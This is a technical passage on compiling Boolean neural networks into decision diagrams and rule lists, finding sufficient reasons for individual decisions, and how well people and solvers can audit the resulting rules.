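A program counts the inputs that get a yes by working up from the bottom of the diagram. At node 4, half of the inputs lead to yes. At node 2 the share is the average of 1 and 1/2, or 3/4, and at node 3 it is the average of 1/2 and 0, or 1/4. At node 1 it is the average of these two shares, or 1/2, so the neuron approves four of the eight possible applicants. The program visits each node once, so the work depends on the size of the diagram, not on the number of rows in the truth table.

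A similar pass finds the smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse a decision, which Shi and colleagues call the decision's robustness. At each node, the program takes the smaller of two numbers, the distance from the exit that matches the applicant's value and 1 plus the distance from the other exit. For an applicant with an income, a home and no missed payment, the distance is 1 at nodes 3 and 4, and 2 at nodes 1 and 2, so two facts must change for the decision to become a refusal. Shi and colleagues prove that the same problem is co-NP-complete for a classifier written as an SoP.

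Diagrams also make it easy to compare classifiers. For a given order of inputs, each Boolean function has only one OBDD with no duplicate nodes or unnecessary tests, so two networks compute the same function exactly when their diagrams for that order match. The three-input not-all-equal network has two minimal SoPs with no rule in common, but only one diagram for each order. Negating a function only swaps "yes" and "no" at the ends of the paths.

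### How large a neuron's diagram gets

A decision diagram can test whether at least 13 of 25 literals are true by checking them in order and counting the true and false ones. It returns yes at the thirteenth true literal or no at the thirteenth false one. Before each check, it has counted 0 to 12 true literals and 0 to 12 false ones, so there are 13 × 13 = 169 possible pairs of counts, and the diagram needs one node for each.

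Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, arrange these nodes in a grid, where a true literal leads one row down and a false literal leads one column to the right. A k-of-n function needs k rows and n − k + 1 columns, so its diagram has k(n − k + 1) nodes. Other functions with very long SoPs also have small diagrams:

| Function | Products in the minimal SoP | Nodes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
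| 2-of-3 | 3 | 4 |
| 13-of-25 | 5,200,300 | 169 |
| 51-of-101 | about 2 × 10^29 | 2,601 |
| Parity of 20 inputs | 524,288 | 39 |
| Ten blocks of three inputs, none all equal | 59,049 | 50 |
| Ten pairs of inputs, at least one on in each | 1,024 | 20 |

The parity diagram is small because it only has to track whether the number of "on" inputs so far is odd or even.

The diagram saves space because its paths share nodes. It has 169 nodes but 5,200,300 paths to "yes", one for each product in the minimal SoP. Darwiche (2023) warns in *Logic for Explainable AI* that writing one rule per path can make the result exponentially larger than the diagram.

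The order of the tests can matter as much as the choice of representation. The 20-node diagram for ten pairs tests the two members of each pair one after the other. If it tested the first member of every pair before any of the second members, it would need 2,046 nodes, because each combination of first-member values would need its own path. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so programs usually rely on heuristics.

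### Neurons with unequal weights

For a neuron with whole-number weights, the diagram can keep a running sum instead of a count. The loan-screening neuron, for example, can be written as A + B − C ≥ 1. The sum is 0 or 1 after testing A, and 0, 1 or 2 after testing B. An applicant with only an income and one with only a home both have a sum of 1, so they share a node. A sum of 2 guarantees a yes and a sum of 0 guarantees a no, so C needs testing only when the sum is 1.

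In general, each node stands for the next input to test and the sum so far. An input of 1 adds its weight to the sum, and an input of 0 leaves the sum unchanged. Let W be the total of the absolute values of the threshold and all the weights. There are O(W) possible sums, so a neuron with n inputs has a diagram of O(nW) nodes, which takes O(nW) time to build.

Multiplying decimal weights by a power of ten turns them into whole numbers but makes W larger. W is 4 in the whole-number form above. Multiplying the neuron's original decimal weights and threshold by 100 gives W = 115 + 95 + 105 + 52 = 367. The final diagram is the same for these three inputs, but with hundreds of inputs the extra digits can produce many more distinct sums.

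Shi and colleagues measured this effect on a single neuron that reads 256 black-and-white pixels and tells a handwritten 0 from a 1. It was about 97.8% accurate with weights rounded to one digit and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits the program ran out of memory for all ten trained neurons.

Chan and Darwiche proved in 2003 that O(2^(n/2)) nodes are enough for the decision diagram of a neuron with n inputs and arbitrary weights. After the first i inputs there are at most 2^i different sums. Sums that lead to the same output for every setting of the remaining inputs can share a node, and because those n − i inputs can add at most 2^(n−i) different amounts, about 2^(n−i) nodes are enough at that level. The first limit is smaller near the top of the diagram and the second near the bottom, and they meet in the middle at about 2^(n/2).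 With 40 inputs this gives at most about three million nodes, while the minimal SoP can need 138 billion products. With 256 inputs, however, the bound grows to around 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. Compiling a neuron with arbitrary weights is NP-hard, so a much better general guarantee is unlikely.

### Compiling a whole network

Once every neuron has a diagram, Shi and colleagues turn the diagrams into circuits and connect them as the neurons are connected. The combined circuit may be hard to analyse, so a program works through it from the inputs to the output and builds a new diagram for each gate by combining the diagrams of that gate's inputs.

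In the not-all-equal network, the output is true when the first hidden neuron ("a or b or c") is true and the second ("a and b and c") is not. Each hidden neuron has a diagram of three nodes. The program goes through both diagrams together, starting with the test of a. If a is on, the first neuron is true, so the output is true unless b and c are both on. If a is off, the second neuron is false, so the output is true if b or c is on. Each case needs two more nodes, so the combined diagram has five.

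Combining two diagrams with s and t nodes takes time at most proportional to s × t. One such step is fast, but a long series of them can still take exponential time.

For whole networks, Shi and colleagues use sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), which branch on conditions that can involve several inputs. An SDD node divides the inputs into two groups. It lists conditions on the first group, exactly one of which is always true, and pairs each with a condition on the second group. For the loan-screening neuron, the groups could be {A, B} and {C}:

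- If A and B are both on, the answer is yes.
- If exactly one of them is on, the answer is yes when C is off.
- If neither is on, the answer is no.

Every OBDD is a special case of an SDD, and for some functions the smallest SDD is exponentially smaller than the smallest OBDD. Counting and negation still take time proportional to the size of the diagram.

### What the diagrams revealed about digit classifiers

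Shi and colleagues tested the method on the USPS handwritten digits, using black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. Each network distinguished between two digits. A 3 × 3 filter moved across the image in steps of two pixels and produced a 7 × 7 grid, a 2 × 2 filter reduced this to a 3 × 3 grid, and a final neuron took that grid as input. The researchers trained the networks with smooth activations, then replaced these with step functions.

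The network that classified images of 0 and 1 was 98.74% accurate, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. The full truth table would have 2^256 rows, or about 10^77. The diagram proved that a block of pixels near the middle of the image never affected the answer, which testing sample images could only have suggested. The only second-layer filter output that depended on those pixels made no difference to the final neuron.

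For one image of a 0, the shortest explanation was three white pixels. The network classifies any image with those three pixels white as a 0, whatever the other 253 are. Shi and colleagues set the other pixels so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. The explanation was correct, and it revealed a weakness that the network's accuracy did not show.

They also trained two networks with the same architecture but different random starting points to tell the digit 1 from the digit 2. To calculate a network's average robustness, the program finds and counts all the images whose classification does not change under any single pixel flip, then those whose classification does not change under any two flips, and so on.

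| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |

Shi and colleagues stress that two networks of similar accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. However, average robustness over all possible images is hard to interpret because nearly all of those images are random speckle, and the gap is much smaller on real digits. Network 2 also makes about two-thirds more errors than Network 1. Its decision diagram is smaller, so a function that is easier to represent is not necessarily the better classifier.

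### Where compilation fails

Unless P = NP, any method for compiling networks into OBDDs or SDDs will be slow for some networks or produce very large diagrams. This is because an OBDD or SDD makes it easy to tell whether at least one input leads to "yes", and Liu and colleagues proved that this question is NP-hard for networks.

Compiling even a small network can be slow and produce a large circuit. In *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, Bertossi and León (2023) compiled a binarised network with 13 binary inputs and 13 hidden neurons that predicts whether homes in a district of California are expensive. Turning the network into a logical formula took 1.3 hours, and turning the formula into a circuit took less than a second. The circuit had 18,671 nodes, more than twice the number of rows in the network's truth table (8,192).

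Every hidden neuron in this network is connected to every input, so the inputs are as interconnected as possible. The computation needed to build the SDD grows exponentially with tree-width, a measure of this interconnection. The digit networks had many more inputs but were probably easier to compile, because each filter was connected to only a small patch of the image.

Bertossi and León built the circuit to calculate Shap scores, which measure how much each feature contributed to a decision. Scoring 100 districts took 4.2 minutes with the circuit and 7.7 hours by applying the definition to the network's outputs. Compiling the circuit saves more time here than it takes, but the comparison overstates the benefit because a faster method is possible without the circuit. With only 8,192 rows, a program could average the table one feature at a time, which takes about 100,000 additions per district.

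For larger networks, the diagram has to be restricted to some of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier method, which learned the diagram by querying the network, handled only very small networks, such as one with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons. Their own program builds diagrams directly from the k-of-n functions and handles networks with up to 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, but only for a chosen region of inputs, such as the images within a few pixel flips of a given one. Within that region, the program can count exactly how many images the network misclassifies, between 5 and 1,340 times faster than an earlier approximate method.

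### Finding one reason for one decision

A bank that has to justify a particular refusal can look for one prime implicant of the negation of the network's function that is true of the applicant. It may not need a diagram of the whole network. Researchers call the result a prime-implicant explanation, a sufficient reason or an abductive explanation. Finding one requires neither a truth table nor a covering chart.

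The usual method starts with the set of all the applicant's feature values and goes through them one at a time. For each value, a solver looks for an input that matches the other values still in the set but gets the opposite decision. If no such input exists, the method drops the value; otherwise it keeps it.

Take the applicant with an income, a home and no missed payment:

1. Try dropping the income. Everyone with a home and no missed payment gets a yes, so the method drops it.
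2. Try dropping the home. Someone with no missed payment but no income or home gets a no, so the home stays.
3. Try dropping the clean record. Someone with a home, no income and a missed payment gets a no, so the clean record stays.

The reason is "home and no missed payment". One pass through the values is enough because if dropping a value breaks the guarantee while other values are still fixed, dropping it later, with fewer values fixed, would break it too. A network with 784 inputs therefore needs at most 784 solver calls, although any of them could be slow.

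The answer depends on the order of the attempts. Starting with the clean record would have given "income and home" for the same applicant. When all 25 literals of a 13-of-25 neuron are true, each of its 5,200,300 prime implicants is a valid reason for the decision.

### Minimal reasons are not always the shortest

This method finds a subset-minimal reason, one from which no value can be removed, but a different reason may be shorter. For example, if the function is "x1 or (x2 and x3 and x4)" and all four inputs are on, a method that drops x1 first ends with the reason "x2 and x3 and x4", although x1 alone would be enough.

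According to Darwiche, finding a shortest reason is hard even for a decision tree, while finding a subset-minimal one takes only polynomial time. For neural networks, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that a simplified version of the shortest-reason problem is already NP-complete. In that version, the features outside the reason switch to one fixed set of alternative values, so the solver doesn't have to check every combination.

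Izza and colleagues measured subset-minimal reasons on seven binarised networks, each trained to tell apart two MNIST digits in black and white. The average reason for each network contained between 18.6 and 29.7 of the 784 pixels, and each reason took about half a second to find. These reasons are exact, and each is likely to be far smaller than any SoP for the network.

They then shortened the reasons by requiring only that at least 99% of the images with the chosen pixel values get the same classification. This reduced the averages to between 9 and 12.6 pixels, but the average time rose to between 28 and 345 seconds. For the digits 0 and 8, 11 of 100 attempts ran out of time. Counting how many images keep their classification is harder than finding one that doesn't. The 99% is measured over all ways of filling in the other pixels, most of which look nothing like a digit, so it is a poor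 guide to how often the reason holds for real handwriting.

The problem is still hard if we measure the percentage on actual data instead. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method finds subset-minimal reasons of this kind for every neural network.

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) extends exact reasons to networks whose neurons send pulses over several time steps. The networks take 28 × 28 images of digits as input and have one hidden layer of 8 to 128 neurons. On all ten digits, networks that ran for four time steps were 91% to 92% accurate, compared with 85% to 87% for one step, but the extra steps make it much harder to find a reason. The researchers also compared their reasons with Shap scores, which can assign importance to pixels that have no effect on the decision, whereas a subset-minimal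 reason can't include such pixels.

### Which questions a representation can answer

A reason for one decision is only one of the things an auditor may want. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, examine nine kinds of question. In the loan example, they include:

- Which of this applicant's facts are enough for the decision?
- What is the smallest change that would reverse it?
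- How many possible applicants does the classifier approve?
- Does every approval require an income?
- Is home ownership irrelevant?
- Can gaining an income ever turn an approval into a refusal?

All nine kinds have efficient methods for decision trees but are NP-hard for SoPs, Boolean neural networks and binarised networks. By this measure, converting a network into an SoP gains nothing, even if the SoP is short enough to store.

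This is consistent with the earlier point that a rule list quickly shows whether the classifier ever approves someone with a missed payment, because Audemard and colleagues require a method to handle both verdicts. An SoP for "yes" makes some questions about approvals easy. If it is minimal, any product that is true of an approved applicant is already a prime-implicant explanation. But it can be hard to tell from the same list whether the classifier refuses anyone. Counting approvals is also hard, because the products overlap.

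The results describe the worst case, and Audemard and colleagues say experiments are needed to show how hard the questions are in practice. Izza and colleagues computed explanations for real binarised networks in half a second, so one of these questions can be easy in practice. "Efficient" is also relative to the size of the representation, and a decision tree can be huge. A tree for the 13-of-25 neuron needs 10,400,600 leaves because it can't share nodes as the 169-node diagram does.

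### What a reader gets from a diagram or a reason

A diagram with 5,900 nodes is no easier to read than a long rule list. It is meant for a program to query, and the answers can be short even when the diagram is large. The reader has to trust the program and know which questions to ask. Someone who never asks whether three pixels can decide the result could miss that problem, even if the answers to their other questions are accurate.

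A reason for a single decision is short enough to read, but even a thousand such reasons don't tell us how the classifier behaves on inputs that none of them covers. When a decision has several correct reasons, a bank could also choose the one that sounds most acceptable.

Darwiche addresses the last problem with the complete reason, a single formula that combines all the sufficient reasons for a decision. An OBDD yields it in time proportional to the diagram's size. In one of Darwiche's examples, a classifier diagnoses a disease in a patient who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. The complete reason is "diabetes and (overweight or blood type A)", so there are two sufficient reasons, and diabetes is part of both. The formula also shows that the diagnosis would be reversed if the patient did not have diabetes, but not if only the patient's weight were different.

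However, the complete reason can be as complicated as the classifier. When all 25 literals of the 13-of-25 neuron are true, the complete reason for that decision is the neuron's entire function.

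## Whether a person can audit the rules

Even when minimisation succeeds, a person still has to use the resulting rules. Researchers have tested how well people can do this, but only with much shorter lists of rules than most networks need.

### How length affects readers

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, ran six experiments with rules about imaginary aliens. Three were about which foods an alien would like in various situations, and three about which drugs would treat its symptoms. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. A typical rule was that an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy.

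Participants answered three kinds of question. They worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked someone else's recommendation, or decided if changing one fact would affect whether a recommendation was right. The researchers told them to put accuracy before speed.

One pair of experiments varied the size of the rule set, which had 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each line's output. Another pair varied the number of new concepts, which are groups of conditions that recur in several rules. The last pair varied how often the relevant facts appeared. The table shows the estimated change in the time people took to answer correctly.

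| Change | Drug experiments | Food experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts written out inside the rules, not named separately | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more appearance of the relevant facts | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |
| A "what if" question instead of a prediction (size experiments) | +21.0 s | +13.7 s |

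The effect of repeated facts could easily be due to chance. The effect of size on time is statistically significant only in the food experiments according to the paper's text, but only in the drug experiments according to the figures in its results table.

Size had no significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because participants took extra time to avoid mistakes. A fuller account of the experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), reports much lower accuracy in pilot studies that rushed people, which supports this explanation. An auditor with a deadline may therefore make more mistakes than these results suggest.

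People were also significantly less accurate on "what if" questions than on predictions. Auditors need to ask such questions, for example to find out whether a bank would have made the same decision about someone of a different race or gender.

The results come from people who were already fairly good at the task. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but analysed answers from only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Some of those who failed were probably rushing to collect their $3, but the researchers also think the rules were hard for people without training.

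### The supposed limit of 50 literals

Soegeng and colleagues cite this study for their limit of 50 literals, above which they call rule sets "functionally unintelligible". They also cite it as evidence that mental effort grows non-linearly.

The study supports neither claim. It didn't test for a cut-off, and it fitted straight lines to the results. Its largest rule set had ten lines, each with five output terms and at least one condition, for a total of at least 60 terms. Participants took longer with this set, but there was no sign that they stopped understanding it.

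This doesn't show that people can cope with much longer lists, because nobody in the study saw more than ten lines. If each extra line added about 1.1 seconds, one decision with Mereani and Howe's 2,560 rules would take about 45 minutes. A limit of 50 literals may still be a sensible target for designers, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer it to 30 or 100.

Other studies also suggest that concise rules save time. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 undergraduates on a machine-learning course used rules from several programs to make predictions for two cases. They took less than half as long with the paper's own concise rules as with rules from two older programs, CBA and RIPPER. However, the rules also differed in content and format, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

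People do not always find shorter rules more convincing. *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) questions the common assumption that simpler rules are more interpretable, focusing on how plausible people find rules. Lage and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand.

Detail can also make readers less critical. Lage and colleagues describe research by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan on systems that advise doctors, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short or missing explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. An auditor needs to find faults, so a long explanation that inspires confidence could hinder the audit.

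### Rules that list and rules that count

A neuron with weights of +1 and −1 can be written either as a list of products or as "at least k of these n". Ghoukasian and Kratsios cite evidence against majority votes from experiments by Jakub Szymanik and Marcin Zajenkowski, in which people were slower and less accurate with "more than half" than with "all" or "some".

Szymanik and Zajenkowski (2008), in *Comprehension of Simple Quantifiers*, explain such differences by how much a simple machine would need to remember. The machine looks at objects one at a time and decides whether a sentence about them is true:

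- For "all", it only has to remember whether it has found an exception.
- For "at least 3", it needs four states, for having found none, one, two, or three or more.
- For "an even number", it needs two states, however many objects there are.
- For "more than half", no fixed number of states is enough if the number of objects is unlimited, because the machine has to compare two counts that can grow indefinitely.

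They timed people judging such sentences against pictures, and the results supported the distinction between sentences that need this extra memory and those that don't. In a second experiment, people judged sentences with phrases such as "more than half" significantly faster when the objects were in a helpful order. In *Quantifiers and Working Memory*, Szymanik and Zajenkowski compared sentences about small numbers, large numbers, parity and proportions in a task that placed demands on memory, and again found support for the model.

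By this account, a neuron's rule is more like "at least 3" than "more than half". A neuron has a fixed number of inputs, so "more than half of these 25" means "at least 13", and counting to 13 takes 14 states. The evidence against "more than half" is therefore weaker against k-of-n rules than it first appears. But counting to 13 is still harder than counting to 3. A neuron's literals also mix facts that must be true with facts that must be false, while the sentences in these experiments counted objects of a single kind.

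For larger neurons, a sum-of-products (SoP) list is much harder to audit than a counting rule. The minimal SoP of a 5-of-9 neuron has 126 products and 630 literals. To confirm a refusal from the list, a reader must check that all 126 products fail, whereas counting the satisfied inputs takes at most nine checks. With only three inputs, both forms are easy to use, and the list also shows each sufficient combination.

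Counting also helps answer "what if" questions. If seven of the nine literals are true and the threshold is five, any two literals can change without reversing the decision. A reader of the 126 products would have to search the list to find this out.

Lage and colleagues did not test counting rules, and Szymanik and Zajenkowski did not test equivalent lists of products, so this comparison is based on arithmetic. Designers who use counting rules should state the number rather than write "most". Denić and Szymanik, in *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?*, report evidence that people sometimes take "most" to mean "significantly more than half", so a reader of "most of these 25" might expect a refusal at 13.

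### When a short rule hides what the network does

Don't-cares make rules shorter and easier to read, but they can remove the behaviour an auditor is looking for. For example, the three-input not-all-equal network outputs "no" on rows 000 and 111. If neither row occurs in the data and the minimiser treats both as don't-cares, the rule becomes "always yes".

The rule "always yes" is as short as possible and agrees with the network on every recorded case, so testing it on the same data can't reveal where the two differ. Suppose "yes" means accepting a login, and the network rejects two suspicious patterns that aren't in the data, one of which is 111. An auditor who reads the rule will wrongly conclude that the network accepts every login. If the company replaces the network with the rule, an attacker who sends 111 will get in.

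Rare cases can disappear in the same way without an attack. The heart data used for TT-Sparse has 918 patients, about 734 of whom are available for training. A combination that occurs in one patient in 1,000 has a 48% chance of being absent from a random sample of 734 patients. If it is absent, it counts as a don't-care, and the minimiser can give it either output, regardless of what the trained node would have output.

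The usual defence of don't-cares is that some rows are impossible, and it holds for those rows. The cut-off bits that Soegeng and colleagues use create many such rows. With cut-offs at 200 and 240, no patient can have cholesterol above 240 but not above 200. If the network requires both bits to be on, the minimiser can shorten "above 200 and above 240" to "above 240", and the rule still matches the network for every patient.

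Six cut-offs for one measurement give 64 combinations of bits, of which only seven are possible. A category with four values, each with its own bit, has 16 combinations, of which only four are possible. Leaving the impossible combinations out of the don't-care set would make the rules longer without adding any information about real patients.

The hazard comes from treating impossible rows and unseen rows alike. Soegeng and colleagues' procedure does this, so their average rule lengths don't show how much of the shortening comes from each. It is safer to minimise twice, once with only the impossible rows as don't-cares and once with the unseen rows as well. The two versions differ on rows where the minimiser assigned an output to shorten the rule.

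Ghoukasian and Kratsios avoid a mismatch between rules and network by building the network from the rules. Espresso can still assign arbitrary outputs to rows missing from its small tables, but the finished network produces the same outputs. An auditor can therefore trust that the rules describe the network, but still has to ask whether those outputs are right.

### What it means when something is missing from the list

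A reader may assume that a combination missing from the rules doesn't matter. For the not-all-equal network, one minimal list is

(a and not b) or (b and not c) or (c and not a).

The list omits the product "a and not c", although it guarantees a yes. When a is on and c is off, the first rule applies if b is off and the second applies if b is on. The product is also a prime implicant and appears in the other minimal list. It is missing from this one only because the listed rules already cover its cases.

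If an exact list never mentions an input, that input has no effect on the network's decisions, because the list reproduces them without it. When the list is also minimal, every input it mentions affects some decision, because each product is a prime implicant, and if any literal were removed, the product would no longer guarantee the network's output. An auditor can therefore tell from an exact minimal list whether a network uses someone's age, even though a different minimal list might give different reasons for individual decisions.

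Treating unseen rows as don't-cares breaks this guarantee. In the loan example, the bank had records of four kinds of applicant, and the rules "A" (income) and "not C" (no missed payment) each fitted all four, though the network uses all three inputs. If C stood for a protected characteristic instead of a missed payment, the bank could publish the rule "A" and appear not to use that characteristic.

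The published rule can also change when the network hasn't. Suppose the network refuses a new applicant who has an income, no home and a missed payment. The rule "A" no longer fits the records but "not C" does, so one new record switches the explanation from income to payment history.

An auditor can guard against these problems by asking for the don't-care rows and a list of the essential prime implicants, since the others may have been chosen arbitrarily.

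### Short rules with obscure literals

Lage and colleagues gave their participants ordinary words and a glossary showing, for example, which foods counted as grains. Rules extracted from a network are often harder to interpret. Soegeng and colleagues print a rule set from another program, GOSDT, that has only 14 literals. Its first rule assigns a case to class 0 if "Feature_0 > −0.62". To understand this rule, the reader needs to know what the feature measures, and the negative cut-off suggests that someone has rescaled it.

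Even a familiar measurement can have an obscure cut-off. TT-Sparse's heart model tests whether cholesterol is below 167.63. Soegeng and colleagues choose cut-offs that divide the training data into groups of roughly equal size, so the choice of 167.63 reflects the patients in the sample rather than a medical reason.

Rules about hidden neurons are also harder to audit because the reader must learn each neuron as a new concept. In the alien experiments, each new concept added about six seconds, even though its definition used everyday words. To the researchers' surprise, people were faster when the rules spelled out the concept each time than when they named it and defined it separately. This suggests that naming hidden neurons may not help much, but writing out every neuron's definition in full can make the rules exponentially longer.

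A program can confirm that a model follows a rule, but finding some errors in the rule requires a person who knows what its literals mean. Lage and colleagues recall a model for predicting complications from pneumonia, which Rich Caruana and colleagues examined in 2015. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, so using it as a reason to give them less care would be dangerous.

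### What a program can check

Finding out whether a rule is sensible requires a reader, but finding out whether it matches the network does not. Wurm studies how hard it is for a program to check extracted rules. In the loan example, the main checks ask these questions:

| Check | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the network approve everyone with an income and a home? | co-NP-complete |
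| Monotonicity | Is it true that gaining an income never turns an approval into a refusal? | co-NP-complete |
| Consistency | Could any network obey all these rules at once? | co-NP-hard |
| Exhaustiveness | Do the rules settle the answer for every applicant? | co-NP-hard |

For correctness and monotonicity, a single counterexample is enough to refute a false rule, but confirming a true one can be slow. To check monotonicity, a program can put two copies of the network side by side, give the second an input at least as favourable as the first copy's, and look for a case where only the first outputs yes.

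Wurm's proof for Boolean networks uses rules with complicated conditions. It takes any logical formula F and forms the rule "if F is true, the network's output is impossible". This rule holds only if F is never true, which is hard to determine whatever the network does. An extracted rule usually has a much simpler condition, a single product, but the network itself can still make the rule hard to check. Liu and colleagues' translation of 3SAT into a network does this even for the rule "the answer is always no".

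The last two checks concern only the rules. They matter most when approvals and refusals have separate lists. For example, the rules "income means yes" and "missed payment means no" give contradictory answers for an applicant with both an income and a missed payment, and no answer for an applicant with neither. A single SoP avoids both problems because, by convention, the answer is yes if at least one product is true and no otherwise.

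Consistency is easy to check when every condition is a product. Two products can both be true unless some input appears plain in one and negated in the other, so a program only has to compare each approval rule with each refusal rule. With 2,560 rules on each side, this takes about 6.6 million comparisons. Exhaustiveness is hard to check even for products, because the program must determine whether any combination of input values satisfies none of the rules.

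Wurm also proves that no finite set of ordinary or M-of-N rules can completely determine a non-constant ReLU network with real-valued inputs and outputs. One can always alter such a network slightly within a region where the rules don't distinguish between inputs, and all the rules will still hold. By contrast, a Boolean network has finitely many possible inputs, so its canonical form always describes it completely.

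### Auditing thousands of rules with a solver

To check an exact SoP against a network, a solver needs two kinds of query. For each product, it fixes the inputs in that product to the values that make it true, then searches for values of the other inputs that the network classifies as negative. A single query for the whole list then searches for an input that the network classifies as positive but that makes every product false. If the solver proves that no such inputs exist, the list matches the network exactly.

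A list of 2,560 products therefore needs 2,561 queries. The solver can run them separately, and each failure produces a specific input that a person can examine. The final query also suits the format most SAT solvers use. A product is false when at least one of its literals is false, so each product becomes an OR of its negated literals, and all of these ORs must be true.

Mereani and Howe's exact rules can be checked without a solver. They have only 16 inputs, so a program can compare the rules with the network on all 65,536 rows. Solvers become useful when the table is too large to fill in but a solver can still handle the network. Izza and colleagues took about half a second to find a reason for a decision by a binarised network with 784 inputs, and finding one such reason can require hundreds of queries. Even at half a second per product, checking 2,560 products would take about 21 minutes.

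The final query could take much longer, because it doesn't fix any inputs in advance. Wurm reports no running times, and a worst-case result can't predict how a solver will do on a particular network, so an auditor has to run the query to find out. A query that times out should be counted as unanswered, not as a pass.

A solver can also handle don't-cares and missing rules. The auditor can require the input to be possible, for instance that cholesterol above 240 is also above 200, without assuming that the input resembles past data. In the login example, the solver would then find 000 or 111, which shows that "always yes" is wrong. The solver can also test a product that isn't in the list, such as "a and not c", or check whether changing a protected characteristic alone can ever reverse a decision.

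Using a solver to find a counterexample is less useful for approximate rules. Their designers already know that the rules differ from the network on some inputs, so a single counterexample adds little, and for an image classifier it may be random speckle. An auditor would rather know how often the rules fail on realistic images, but a solver would need a formula for "looks like a digit" to search only those images.
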